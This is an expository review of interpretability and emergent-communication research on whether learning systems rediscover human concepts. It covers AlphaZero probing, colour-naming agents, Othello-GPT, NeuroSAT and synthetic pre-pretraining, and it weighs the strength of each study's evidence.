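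AlphaZero's choices also varied between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, many players today consider two of Black's replies, the Berlin Defence and an older pawn move, about equally good. Two of four training runs gave the Berlin Defence probabilities of 89% and 93%, and the other two gave the pawn move 86% and 89%. When two options are about equally good, chance seems to decide which one the network settles on.

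Some of the resemblance to human concepts also faded as AlphaZero improved. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to read from the network's later blocks. The match with Stockfish's threats score rose and then fell. AlphaZero may have developed its own way of judging material and threats, or it may have kept Stockfish's versions in a form that a linear probe cannot read. If its concepts did move away from the human ones, this would count against the strongest version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which more capable learners should agree more.

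A few of the differences arise from how the two programs search. The researchers examined the 12 positions where their probe most overestimated White's prospects compared with Stockfish. In all of them, White could capture Black's queen in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's search continues until such exchanges are over, so its evaluation function does not have to anticipate them, whereas AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through. Programs that play the same game can therefore need different concepts, depending on what the rest of the program does.

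### From representation to use in Hex

*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an AlphaZero-style program for the board game Hex both represents and uses human concepts. Hex players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The study tested nine concepts from guides for human players. In a "bridge", for example, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one, the player can fill the other, so the pieces are as good as connected. A "dead cell" cannot affect the result, whoever fills it.

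The researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept, some containing the pattern and some not, and trained linear probes on 21 saved copies of the network. As a control, they scrambled the cells of every board in the same way, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns that matter in Hex. Probes did better on the real boards for most concepts. The researchers also built 100 test positions per concept. In the tests for useful patterns such as the bridge, the program would win if it used the concept and lose if it did not.

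By the end of training, the program passed the tests for all the useful patterns, but in about 25% of the tests for dead cells and similar cases, it filled a cell that could not affect the result. Those concepts were also harder to read with probes. Training rewards only winning, so it does not penalize a wasted move that doesn't change the result. People teach each other about dead cells because the concept saves effort and can be proved correct, but it is often useless to a learner with AlphaZero's goal.

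The full program, with its search, began to pass the tests about halfway through training, before the probes improved. This timing suggests that rediscovery began with the search, which worked out the consequences of moves and so found ones that use a bridge. The network then came to represent the pattern as it learned to imitate the search. Lovering and colleagues did not test whether changing the representation changes the move, so their results do not show that the representation found by the probes causes the behavior measured by the tests. All the tests for useful patterns require the program to stop an opponent who is about to win.

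### Concepts that people did not have

Human concepts are only part of what AlphaZero learned. McGrath and colleagues also used a method that splits the network's activity into components without starting from a list of concepts, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find concepts that people lacked and teach them to grandmasters.

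Their method compares the sequence of moves that AlphaZero's search prefers with a worse sequence from the same search. Let z_t⁺ be the network's activity after t moves of the preferred sequence and z_t⁻ its activity after t moves of the worse one. The researchers looked for the sparsest vector v that satisfies

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻ for every t.

A vector like this may represent something the better plan achieves and the worse one does not. For plans that avoid a danger, the inequality is reversed.

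Most of these vectors did not describe useful concepts. To find the ones that did, the researchers tried to teach each concept to an earlier copy of AlphaZero that usually chose different moves in positions illustrating it. They trained the copy on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step, which included finding a suitable copy to teach, removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then checked whether patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games reproduced each remaining vector better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1% of those left. A concept's absence from human games is therefore a matter of degree, measured through AlphaZero's own network.

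Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles first tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
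| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before concept training and 24 of 51 after it. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, because the group was tiny and the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect strange moves. With networks, the researchers compared concept training with training on random AlphaZero positions, but the grandmasters had no such comparison group.

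The new concepts appear to combine mostly familiar ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens the black king's position, then retreats it to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The weakness later allows White to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight, which would normally be a bad trade. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they would not have combined them here. AlphaZero's concepts therefore overlap with human ones but are not limited to them, as one would expect if both came from the structure of the game.

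### Programs that learn from human games

A model trained on human games can show what human influence looks like. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 169 million online games to predict what a person would play, given both players' ratings. It chose the human move 53% of the time on average, while Leela, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, did so 45% of the time at best.

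The researchers then probed Maia-2 for some of the concepts from the AlphaZero study. They could read Stockfish's overall evaluation from the network more accurately when they set it to imitate a stronger player. They could read simple facts, such as whether a player has two bishops or can capture the queen, equally well at every rating. Maia-2 has to predict human mistakes, so its representation of a position depends partly on what a player of a given strength would notice. Representing how well a weak player understands king safety would not help AlphaZero.

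Even so, a concept found in Maia-2 may not have come from people. The network's data reflect both human choices and the workings of chess itself, and either could have produced the concept.

A 2025 study of another chess network reached more dramatic conclusions, but that network's training complicates any comparison with AlphaZero. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained the network, a transformer like most language models, on positions from 10 million human games. For each position, the chess engine Stockfish 16 estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, and the transformer learned to predict these estimates, about 15 billion of them. It did not learn to predict the players' moves, but human play had produced the positions. Stockfish 16's evaluation network had also learned from an earlier version that used human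 rules of thumb. The transformer could therefore have reconstructed human concepts from the estimates.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed this transformer for six strategic concepts. With one type of linear probe, accuracy was 70–85% in the early layers but only 50–65% by layer 15. They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting back row, which makes memorised openings useless. The table gives results for four concepts, using the study's most accurate type of probe.

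| Concept | Standard chess (%) | Chess960 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Advancing the kingside pawns | 84.6 | 75.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2 | 72.9 |

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and that its deeper layers become increasingly "alien", but the evidence for both claims is weak. Their abstract describes the decline on Chess960 as 10–20%, whereas accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 11.7 percentage points across all six concepts and three types of probe. The probes were also trained on standard positions, so some of the decline may come from the probes rather than the transformer. When the researchers trained probes on Chess960 positions instead, several concepts scored even lower. They suggest that these positions are harder for the model to interpret, but they had only 40 positions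 per concept, which may be too few to train a good probe.

The decline in deeper layers also occurs in networks that learn without human data. In AlphaZero, threats and some measures of material became harder to read in later layers, and in the Hex program the concepts that matter for long-term plans were clearest in the middle layers. Layers close to the output help choose a move and may no longer need a full description of the position. High scores in the early layers can also overstate what a network has learned, because those layers are close to the encoded board.

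The comparison between AlphaZero and the transformer therefore cannot show what human games contribute, because the two systems differ in architecture, training target and the concepts researchers tested, as well as in their data. A better experiment would train two copies of the same network, one through self-play and one on human games, and use the same probes on both. The retained share would measure how much of each concept remains without human play.

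### What people still supplied

AlphaZero learned without human examples, but people made several choices for it, most importantly the game. Chess has a fixed board, known pieces and a clear winner, and concepts such as mobility are useful because of rules that people wrote. AlphaZero rediscovered consequences of those rules, such as the value of a rook.

People also designed the input. AlphaZero receives the board as a stack of 8-by-8 grids, one for each type of piece on each side, always from the point of view of the player to move, so it does not have to discover that a bishop is a distinct kind of object. Its architecture helps too, because each layer combines information from neighbouring squares. The untrained baseline's low scores are some evidence that the input and architecture alone do not account for the concepts found after training. There is further evidence from Hex, where the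 network that Lovering and colleagues studied received the board as a flat list of cells, with nothing to indicate which ones touch. During training, its first layer came to represent neighbouring cells in similar ways, and eventually recovered the board's layout almost perfectly.

A positive result for a concept is no less informative because people chose which concepts to test. AlphaZero's piece values, for example, would be just as striking if the researchers had tested nothing else.

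The evidence for rediscovery in chess is therefore good, but it does not extend easily to a concept like fairness. In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the players have nothing to share and nobody to compensate. A concept of fairness would not help AlphaZero predict or choose anything, so failing to find one there would not show that fairness is peculiar to humans. Finding king safety in AlphaZero also does not make it more likely that a self-taught system would discover fairness. The chess evidence does support the more general claim that a learner can arrive at a human concept on its own if the concept is useful enough in its environment.

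A test of whether learners rediscover fairness would need an environment where they meet repeatedly, divide things and can refuse to cooperate. But the designers would have to decide what each learner wants and what happens when one refuses an offer. Some of these choices would favour equal shares, and others shares in proportion to work or need, so a designer could easily build one idea of fairness into the payoffs without mentioning it.

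### Language models that set their own tasks

Language models can now train on tasks they set themselves. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a single model write small programming problems and solve them. In some problems, the model is given a program and an input and must work out the output. In others, it must find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets a higher reward for setting problems that are difficult for it but that it can sometimes solve, so the problems become harder as it improves. The models got better at both programming and mathematics without any human-written problems at this stage.

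Later systems vary the idea. *R-Zero* (2025) trains two copies of the same model, one to set challenging problems and the other to solve them. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains a model by having it play against itself in simple games, including tic-tac-toe and a small version of poker, and reports that this also makes the model better at mathematics.

These methods resemble AlphaZero's, but they start from a base model, a language model already pretrained on human text. The "zero" in *Absolute Zero* refers only to the later stage of training. Its Qwen2.5 models had been trained on a large amount of human writing and code before they generated their first problem, including many explanations of even numbers, sorting and proof. If a probe finds one of these concepts afterwards, the model may have kept what it copied from that text, as with any ordinary language model. The rules of poker do not teach algebra,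 so the games in *SPIRAL* must mainly have improved how the model uses mathematics it had already learned during pretraining.

Researchers could probe the model before and after self-play and look for concepts that appear only afterward. Finding one would be evidence that self-play contributed something, but the model could still have built the concept from human ones, or the first probe might have missed it. Starting from random weights, as AlphaZero did, would remove the influence of human text. But a random network can play legal chess if it is given the list of legal moves, whereas it would almost never write a program that runs. Even if it learned to, the programming language would still supply human concepts such as integers, lists and the distinction between true and false.

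## Agents that invent their own signals

Freiesleben and König suggest that people share concepts partly because they have to communicate. AlphaZero can't be used to test this because it has no partner to communicate with. To study the effect of communication by itself, researchers train small neural networks, called agents, that must exchange information but start without a language. If the agents' categories come to resemble human ones, the agents cannot have copied those categories from human words.

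The usual experiment is a referential game, an idea that goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. A sender sees an item, such as a patch of colour, and sends a symbol that has no meaning yet. A receiver sees the symbol and chooses one of several items. If the choice is right, both agents earn a reward. At first the receiver can only guess, but training reinforces the choices that earn rewards, and each symbol gradually comes to stand for a group of items. The rules don't specify which items belong together. If the agents still group them as people do, the human categories may follow from the need to communicate and the structure of the items.

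### Colour names without people

Colour suits this test because the spectrum is continuous and languages divide it in different but not arbitrary ways. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name the same 330 colour chips. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of networks to communicate about these chips. The sender saw one chip and chose one of 1,024 words, enough to give every chip its own name. The receiver saw the word and two chips and had to pick the chip the sender had seen. The researchers varied how different the two chips had to be.

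They then compared the agents' vocabularies with human ones using two measures from earlier work on human languages. The complexity of a naming system is the number of bits its words carry about the colour the sender means:

I(M;W) = H(W) − H(W | M),

where M is the intended colour, W is the word and H is uncertainty in bits. A language with one word for all colours has a complexity of 0. Four equally common words with sharp boundaries give 2 bits, and a separate word for each chip gives log₂ 330, or about 8.4. Accuracy, I(U;W), is how much the word tells the receiver about the actual colour U, with some allowance for confusing close neighbours. More words allow more accuracy, so there is a trade-off. The best possible systems minimise

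I(M;W) − β I(U;W)

for some β of at least 1, which sets how much accuracy counts. Together they form a curve, and a system is efficient if it lies close to that curve.

Human languages lie close to it, and so did the agents' systems. Both were also at the simple end, with the agents' systems between 0.84 and 2.8 bits. The game's demands don't explain this simplicity. In the hardest version, the simplest system the researchers could construct with a perfect score needed 5.39 bits, while the most successful agents used 2.50 bits and chose correctly 95% of the time. The analysis covers only the 60 training runs that reached a success rate of at least 95%. This selection could have removed systems that were too simple, but not ones that were too complex, so it doesn't explain the simplicity either.

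The preference depended on the channel. Words are discrete, so the sender has to pick one. Chaabouni and colleagues relaxed this during training by letting the sender transmit a blend of words, which can carry finer distinctions. Smoother channels produced more complex systems, and those produced with the smoothest channel were also clearly less efficient. A larger sender network did not make the systems more complex, and with a discrete channel it made them simpler.

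Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient colour naming is a general property of discrete communication and does not depend on specifically human biology. However, the experiment represented colours in a way based on human vision. The agents never saw a human colour word, but they received each chip as three coordinates in CIELAB, a colour space designed so that the distance between two colours approximates how different they look to people. The same distances determined which chips could appear together and how much confusion the accuracy measure allowed. An animal with different eyes would find other pairs of colours easy to tell apart, and the experiment doesn't show that its categories would resemble ours.

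### Efficient systems that look nothing like human ones

Two languages can be equally efficient and still have category boundaries in different places. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, showed how common this is. They generated 800 artificial color naming systems by choosing 3 to 10 color chips at random and building a category around each. These systems involved no communication or learning, so they serve much like an untrained baseline for a probe. All were highly efficient, and they tended to be more efficient than human languages. But 38% of them differed from every surveyed language about as much as the examples the researchers had chosen as clearly dissimilar.

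Efficiency is therefore weak evidence that agents have found human categories. Chaabouni and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that their agents' categories "depart to some extent" from human ones. They also note that both kinds of category tend to be convex (roughly, a colour between two greens is also green), but the random systems are convex too.

The other 62% of the random systems resembled some human language by the same standard. This may be partly because the standard is lenient and there are 110 languages to match. The random categories were also compact regions of a space fitted to human vision, which alone may produce much of the resemblance.

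Carlsson and colleagues got closer to human systems by adding generations. A new sender learns from 300 examples of the previous sender's naming, plays the game with a new receiver, and then provides examples for the next generation. When they started this process from the efficient but dissimilar systems, the average distance to the nearest human language fell from 0.38 to 0.25, on a scale where 0 means identical. Most of the agents' three-word systems also resembled human ones, even though the theoretically best three-word system differs from the ones people use.

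Learning across generations and playing the game both seem to matter. Without the game, the systems became too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word for everything. With the game alone, many became more complex than any human language in the survey. The game-only version repeated an experiment from *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* (Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues, 2020), which had reported a near-optimal trade-off. In that game, the receiver gets only the word and has to find the colour among all the chips. The low complexity in the study by Chaabouni and colleagues may therefore depend on details of its game or training.

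The task can also pull categories away from human ones. In *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) imagine a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver keep the car straight. The most useful words for this task are "straight" and "veering". If the passenger instead wants to convey the angle of the wheel as accurately as possible, each word should cover half of the circle, like "left" and "right". In their colour experiment, two kinds of agent trained only for success were on average 0.42 and 0.38 away from human languages. Agents also trained to convey the colour itself and to keep their vocabulary simple were 0.15 away. These averages start from each human language, so they are not comparable with the ones above. The researchers added these pressures because earlier work had found the same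 trade-off in human languages, so the agents did not discover the need for them.

The colour experiments suggest that communication helps to produce human-like categories, but the agents' input, their task and the way they pass on their vocabulary also affect the result.

### Signals about oneself

Wu and Xiao looked for something less tangible than colour, signals that an agent uses to convey and check its own states. Each of their two agents has a private state with three possible values, which it sees only at the first of ten steps. At every step it must choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The correct action is

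(s + c + t) mod 3,

where s is the relevant state, c is a number known to the acting agent and t is the step. Each agent can send one of six symbols or stay silent, and the two share the reward for correct actions.

The agents learned to report their states, which raised their accuracy on the partner's state from 33% (chance) to 91%. Wu and Xiao expected this, since an agent's own state is what its partner lacks. The codes were arbitrary, and no two of the ten training runs produced the same one. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, messages did more harm than good in 51 of 90 combinations.

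Each agent receives an echo of its own message one step later, and in a quarter of cases a random symbol replaces the echoed one. Sending a message carries a small penalty, so agents have a reason to stay silent unless a message is likely to help. The main finding is that after an altered echo, the sender became 11.8 percentage points more likely to speak again, while the partner's behaviour hardly changed. The effect was positive in all ten runs but varied widely in size, and in two runs the agents almost never responded to natural errors.

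To test whether the echo caused this, the researchers trained other agents with the echo permanently silenced. These agents communicated almost as well, but the response disappeared. But silencing the echo also removes an input, so the researchers added two conditions. In one, the echo line carried the agent's messages from a different game, which look realistic but are unrelated to what it just sent. In the other, both agents' messages arrived in random order without labels. The table shows how much more likely an agent was to speak after the researchers altered its copy of one message. This test forces a mismatch, so the effects are larger than the 11.8 points above.

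| Feedback during training | Own message altered (points) | Partner's message altered (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Echo of own message | +23.1 | −0.1 |
| No echo | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Own messages from another game | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| Both messages, unlabelled | +23.5 | +7.0 |

The response therefore depends on feedback about the agent's current message, and agents can learn to tell their own messages from their partner's without a label.

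Wu and Xiao call this self-monitoring and say that the agent compares the echo with what it intended to send. They have good evidence for this. When they replaced a message before it went out, the echo correctly returned what the partner had received, yet the sender responded just as strongly as when they altered only the echo. The agent must therefore be comparing the echo with the symbol it chose, which its memory retains. "Intention" here need only mean that remembered choice.

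The evidence that agents repair their errors is less clear. When they spoke again after such a replacement, they sent the wrong symbol from the echo 39% of the time and their original choice only 5% of the time. Chance would give 14%. The follow-up messages still raised the partner's accuracy by 7.5 points compared with silence. Some of the other replies may have been synonyms for the original symbol, since there were six symbols for three states. Agents trained without an echo also came to represent whether their last message had been altered, but only late in each game. By the final step, a probe could read this from their activity with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for always guessing "unaltered". They presumably inferred it from their partner's behaviour.

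Wu and Xiao present their method as an approach to conscious AI and call the echo mechanism "consciousness-relevant", because several theories of consciousness require a system to represent some of its states as its own. They say they do not claim that the agents are conscious or meet the full requirements of any theory. Whether even "consciousness-relevant" fits depends on how much one reads into "its own". The agents distinguish their own intact messages from altered ones and act on the difference. This qualifies as a rediscovered concept, though the researchers made it worth learning by supplying the echo, penalizing speech and gradually introducing errors during training. It falls far short of a concept of oneself. The agents developed no separate word for "I" and had no use for one, because each had only one partner and always knew who was speaking.

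### When the players already know a language

Language models can play signalling games too. The symbols may be new to them, but they have already learned from human text how people divide the world into categories.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs in the same game. The models were copies of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The 27 items combined three shapes, three colours and three amounts. Players first learned invented labels such as "pikuku" for 15 of the items, then took turns naming an item for their partner to pick out from four. They could change the labels during the game.

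Pairs of people improved from 52% correct in the first round to 80% in the fourth. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round and then stopped improving. Mixed pairs reached 66%. In a final test on all 27 items, 84% of the labels in human pairs were unique, compared with 62% in model pairs, which reused labels for different items. The models' labels were longer, and the order of their parts was more fixed. Some people repeated a label to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes.

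On most of these measures, the mixed pairs' languages were closer to the human ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the model adapts more readily than people do. Some shift toward the human languages is expected, since a person supplied half of the labels during the game.

The differences between people and models may not come mainly from their concepts. People had to remember the labels, whereas the model had its current vocabulary in its prompt. People also saw pictures, but the model received a written description of each item, with separate entries for "shape", "colour" and "amount" and the colours given as English words. The categories were therefore in the input before the game began, and the model only had to attach new labels to them.

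## Training on sequences generated by rules or by other models

The language models that played signalling games had already learned human categories from text. To keep those categories out, researchers can train the same kind of network on sequences that no person wrote. They call such sequences synthetic data, but they also use that term for text written by a language model. When a program plays random legal moves in a board game, the only human choices in its output are the rules of the game. An encyclopedia article written by a language model can still pass on human concepts, even if no person edits it, because the model learned from people.

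### Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small language model whose "words" are moves in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs on the board, which may have changed many times.

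In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the next move in Othello from the moves so far. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square on which players can place a disc. The researchers gave it no information about the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games from human championships. On new games, the copy trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games cannot explain the low error rates, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed all training games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

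They then trained probes to predict from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about half the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Training games | Linear probe (% wrong) | Probe with a hidden layer (% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Human championships | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random legal moves | 20.4 | 1.7 |

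The more powerful probe hardly beat the linear one on the untrained network, so its success on the trained networks reflects something they learned. The network evidently did not need human play to represent the board. There were nearly 180 times as many random games as human ones, so the table doesn't show that human games are worse for learning the board.

Li and colleagues measured how much each square's represented state affected the network's chosen move. In a network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were mostly those that made the move legal. Many other squares also mattered in a network trained on human championship games, presumably because experts consider the whole board. If this second network learned some of the players' strategy, it reconstructed that strategy from their moves.

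To test whether the network uses its representation of the board, the researchers changed its activity until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity unchanged. The method worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce.

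### Mine and yours

The linear probes had performed poorly because of the categories they were trained to distinguish. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to distinguish "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the colour of the player about to move. These probes reached up to 99.6% accuracy. Linear probes for black, white and empty reached at most 75% in their study and about 80% in the original study.

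A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. A linear probe adds up separate pieces of evidence, so it cannot compute this combination, but a probe with a hidden layer can. The directions that Nanda and colleagues found also control the network's predictions. When they added the "mine" or "yours" direction to change a disc's owner, the network averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the intervention.

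The rule for legal moves is the same for both players, so a network that represents the board in terms of "mine" and "yours" needs to learn the rule only once. AlphaZero's designers built this perspective into its input, whereas Othello-GPT developed it during training. The concept is familiar to human players, who also think about their own discs and their opponent's. But a researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that Othello-GPT had no proper representation of the board.

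The network also represents which discs each move flips, although its task doesn't require it to report them. Later in the game, it often computes the legal moves before the layer where its representation of the board is complete, so it may have shortcuts that don't need the full board, such as checking what surrounds an empty square.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen, all learn the board layout and represent it in similar ways. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this result, but so does the convergent abstraction hypothesis, because the models shared a task and its data.

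The random games contain no human traces of the concept, but the program that generated them had to track every disc to know which moves were legal, so Othello-GPT recovered a hidden variable of the process that produced its data. King safety in AlphaZero is a different kind of discovery, because the rules of chess contain no such quantity. Since a network can recover the board from a list of moves, ordinary language models may also recover some of the concepts people used in producing their sentences.

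### Human rules of thumb in a logic solver

NeuroSAT learned concepts that did not appear in the program that made its data. It is a neural network for satisfiability problems, where the task is to determine whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition is met. Each condition, called a clause, is a list of alternatives, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one must hold. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, trained the network on millions of random problems with 10 to 40 variables. The only training signal was whether each problem had a solution, as determined by a conventional solver.

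NeuroSAT represents each problem as a network of variables and clauses that exchange messages over many rounds. By running for more rounds, it could solve problems much larger than those it was trained on. In *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024), Shoham, Cohen and colleagues examined NeuroSAT's activity on problems with 500 to 2,000 variables. The two directions along which the activity varied most accounted for about 98% of the variation, and the researchers compared these directions with ideas from human-designed solvers.

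The clearest match was with "support". A variable supports a clause if it alone makes the clause true under the current trial solution. Changing a variable that supports many clauses would make all those clauses false, so some human-designed methods prefer to change variables with little support. In NeuroSAT, supported clauses should fall on one side of the main direction. This held for 97% of supported clauses in problems the researchers had built around a known solution, 89% in dense random problems, and 61% in sparse ones, where variables support few clauses.

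The representation was also less accurate when NeuroSAT failed. In dense problems that it solved, 81% of the variables with no support fell in the expected range. The share dropped to 60% when it narrowly missed a solution and 46% when it ended far from one. Shoham and colleagues take this as a sign that NeuroSAT relies on the concept. The evidence is suggestive, but a hard problem could cause both the failure and the less accurate representation.

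NeuroSAT's match with the "majority vote" is weaker than it looks. Its trial solution after the first round was exactly this common starting point, in which each variable takes the value that satisfies more clauses. But the network starts with identical representations for all variables, and every clause in these tests has three parts. After one round, variables can therefore differ only in how many clauses each would satisfy if true and how many if false, so the architecture makes something like a majority vote almost inevitable.

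The other match involves backbone variables, which have the same value in every solution. When NeuroSAT solved a benchmark problem, it never placed a backbone variable among those without support. This follows from NeuroSAT's representation of support, because a backbone variable must support at least one clause in any solution, or changing its value would give another solution. The researchers also added a clause that contradicted three backbone variables and inspected 100 plots by eye. NeuroSAT consistently moved those three variables into the range for no support, even though the problems had thousands of other clauses.

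Support is therefore the best candidate for a rediscovered concept. NeuroSAT learned it without examples of human problem-solving, and the training answers don't specify which variables to change.

### Training on patterns before human text

Logic problems and Othello are far removed from everyday language, but researchers have also tried pre-pretraining, which means training a language model on generated patterns before training it on human text. If the first phase makes human text easier to learn, then the model can get part of what it needs from data that people didn't write.

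In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (March 2026), Lee, Han and colleagues reported large benefits from training on rule-generated sequences. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update simultaneously, each based on its own state and its neighbours' states. The researchers used 12-by-12 grids whose cells had ten possible states. The update rule for each sequence was a small network with random weights. They divided each grid into 2-by-2 blocks and turned each block into a token, giving 10,000 (10⁴) possible tokens. Because every sequence followed a different rule, a model could predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from earlier grids.

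The researchers trained models of 400 million to 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 164 million of these tokens before moving to human text, code or mathematics. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction error. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. This first phase lowered perplexity by about 4–6% in most of the main experiments, and models without it needed 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens to reach the same level. It even worked better than a first phase on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary web text.

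Two studies from the following autumn tested these claims. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the gains persist with better training methods and whether they justify the computation. *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the gains persist in larger models and what causes them. Both studies tested sequences generated by cellular automata and sequences of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed.

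| Study | Parameters | Later training tokens | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 400 million–3 billion | 4–98 billion | No first phase, or a first phase on text |
| Stern and colleagues | 179–881 million | 50 million–50 billion | The same computation spent on human text |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 500 million–7 billion | 21–100 billion | No first phase, or an equally long one on text |

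Stern and colleagues repeated one of the March experiments, with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text, and found a 5.4% improvement. They then changed the scale of the random values used to initialize the model's token vectors. This improved the model trained without a first phase by 9.0%, and the advantage of training on cellular automata first disappeared. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from correcting poor starting values.

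The first phase still helped when there was very little human text. In a model with 336 million parameters, it improved predictions after 50 or 100 million tokens of human text, even with the best starting weights. By 1 billion tokens the advantage was gone. When generated data and human text had to share a fixed amount of computation, the generated data never improved predictions. Even when only 100 million tokens of human text were available, training on them again was more useful than training on generated data.

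Automata's surprising advantage over web text may also come partly from how researchers ran the comparison. In earlier studies, including the one from March, researchers trained a model on text in the first phase, then restarted its learning schedule and its optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Stern and colleagues found that this restart made the text-only model worse. Without the restart, the model trained on extra text matched the ordinary baseline.

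The results from Yamaguchi and colleagues are more favourable. They started training models with 500 steps on brackets and measured their average score on ten tests of reading, science and common sense. The score rose by 0.8 percentage points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, while the same number of steps on ordinary text changed it by −0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Two 3-billion-parameter models still had gains of 1.6 and 1.2 points after 100 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters the average gain was 0.6. Training on cellular automata worked about as well as training on brackets in the 3-billion-parameter models.

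The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. The clearest failures in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* are in prediction error on human text, while the gains in the other study are in test scores. A small improvement on particular tasks can disappear in an average over millions of tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues also added the generated data to the human text, so they did not test whether using the same computation another way would have helped more.

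In its largest run, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens, *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* also found no overall improvement across 22 tests, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues reported a gain in their 3-billion-parameter runs. The studies used different tests, text and training methods, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights. Repeating their runs with better starting weights would show how much of the gain is real. So far, the evidence supports a small benefit for some tasks and with very little training text, but not the large, general benefit reported in March.

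### What the patterns teach

Yamaguchi and colleagues found little support for the idea that training on bracket sequences first helps models learn grammar. Earlier work had suggested it would, since sentences also contain phrases inside other phrases. They compared models with and without the bracket phase across 12 combinations of model size and training text. Only one combination showed a stable improvement in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In all 12, models with the bracket phase were better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage, and this improvement was stable in seven.

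The researchers think models learn from the useful patterns to look back for the right item. Matching a closing bracket requires finding a particular earlier position, and so does predicting a cell of an automaton from the previous grid. A task that only required models to drop repeated tokens lowered their average test score by 7.2 points. The researchers think the score fell because a model can do that task by tracking which tokens have appeared, without knowing where.

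The first phase cannot teach a model what words mean. In the cellular automaton experiments, researchers discard the token vectors and the output layer before training on human text, so nothing links a block of cells to "afraid" or "passed pawn". The model may also lose some of the skill it learned in the first phase. Stern and colleagues found that models began to get worse at predicting the generated patterns as soon as training switched to human text. Mixing the patterns into the text throughout training prevented this but did not significantly improve predictions of human text.

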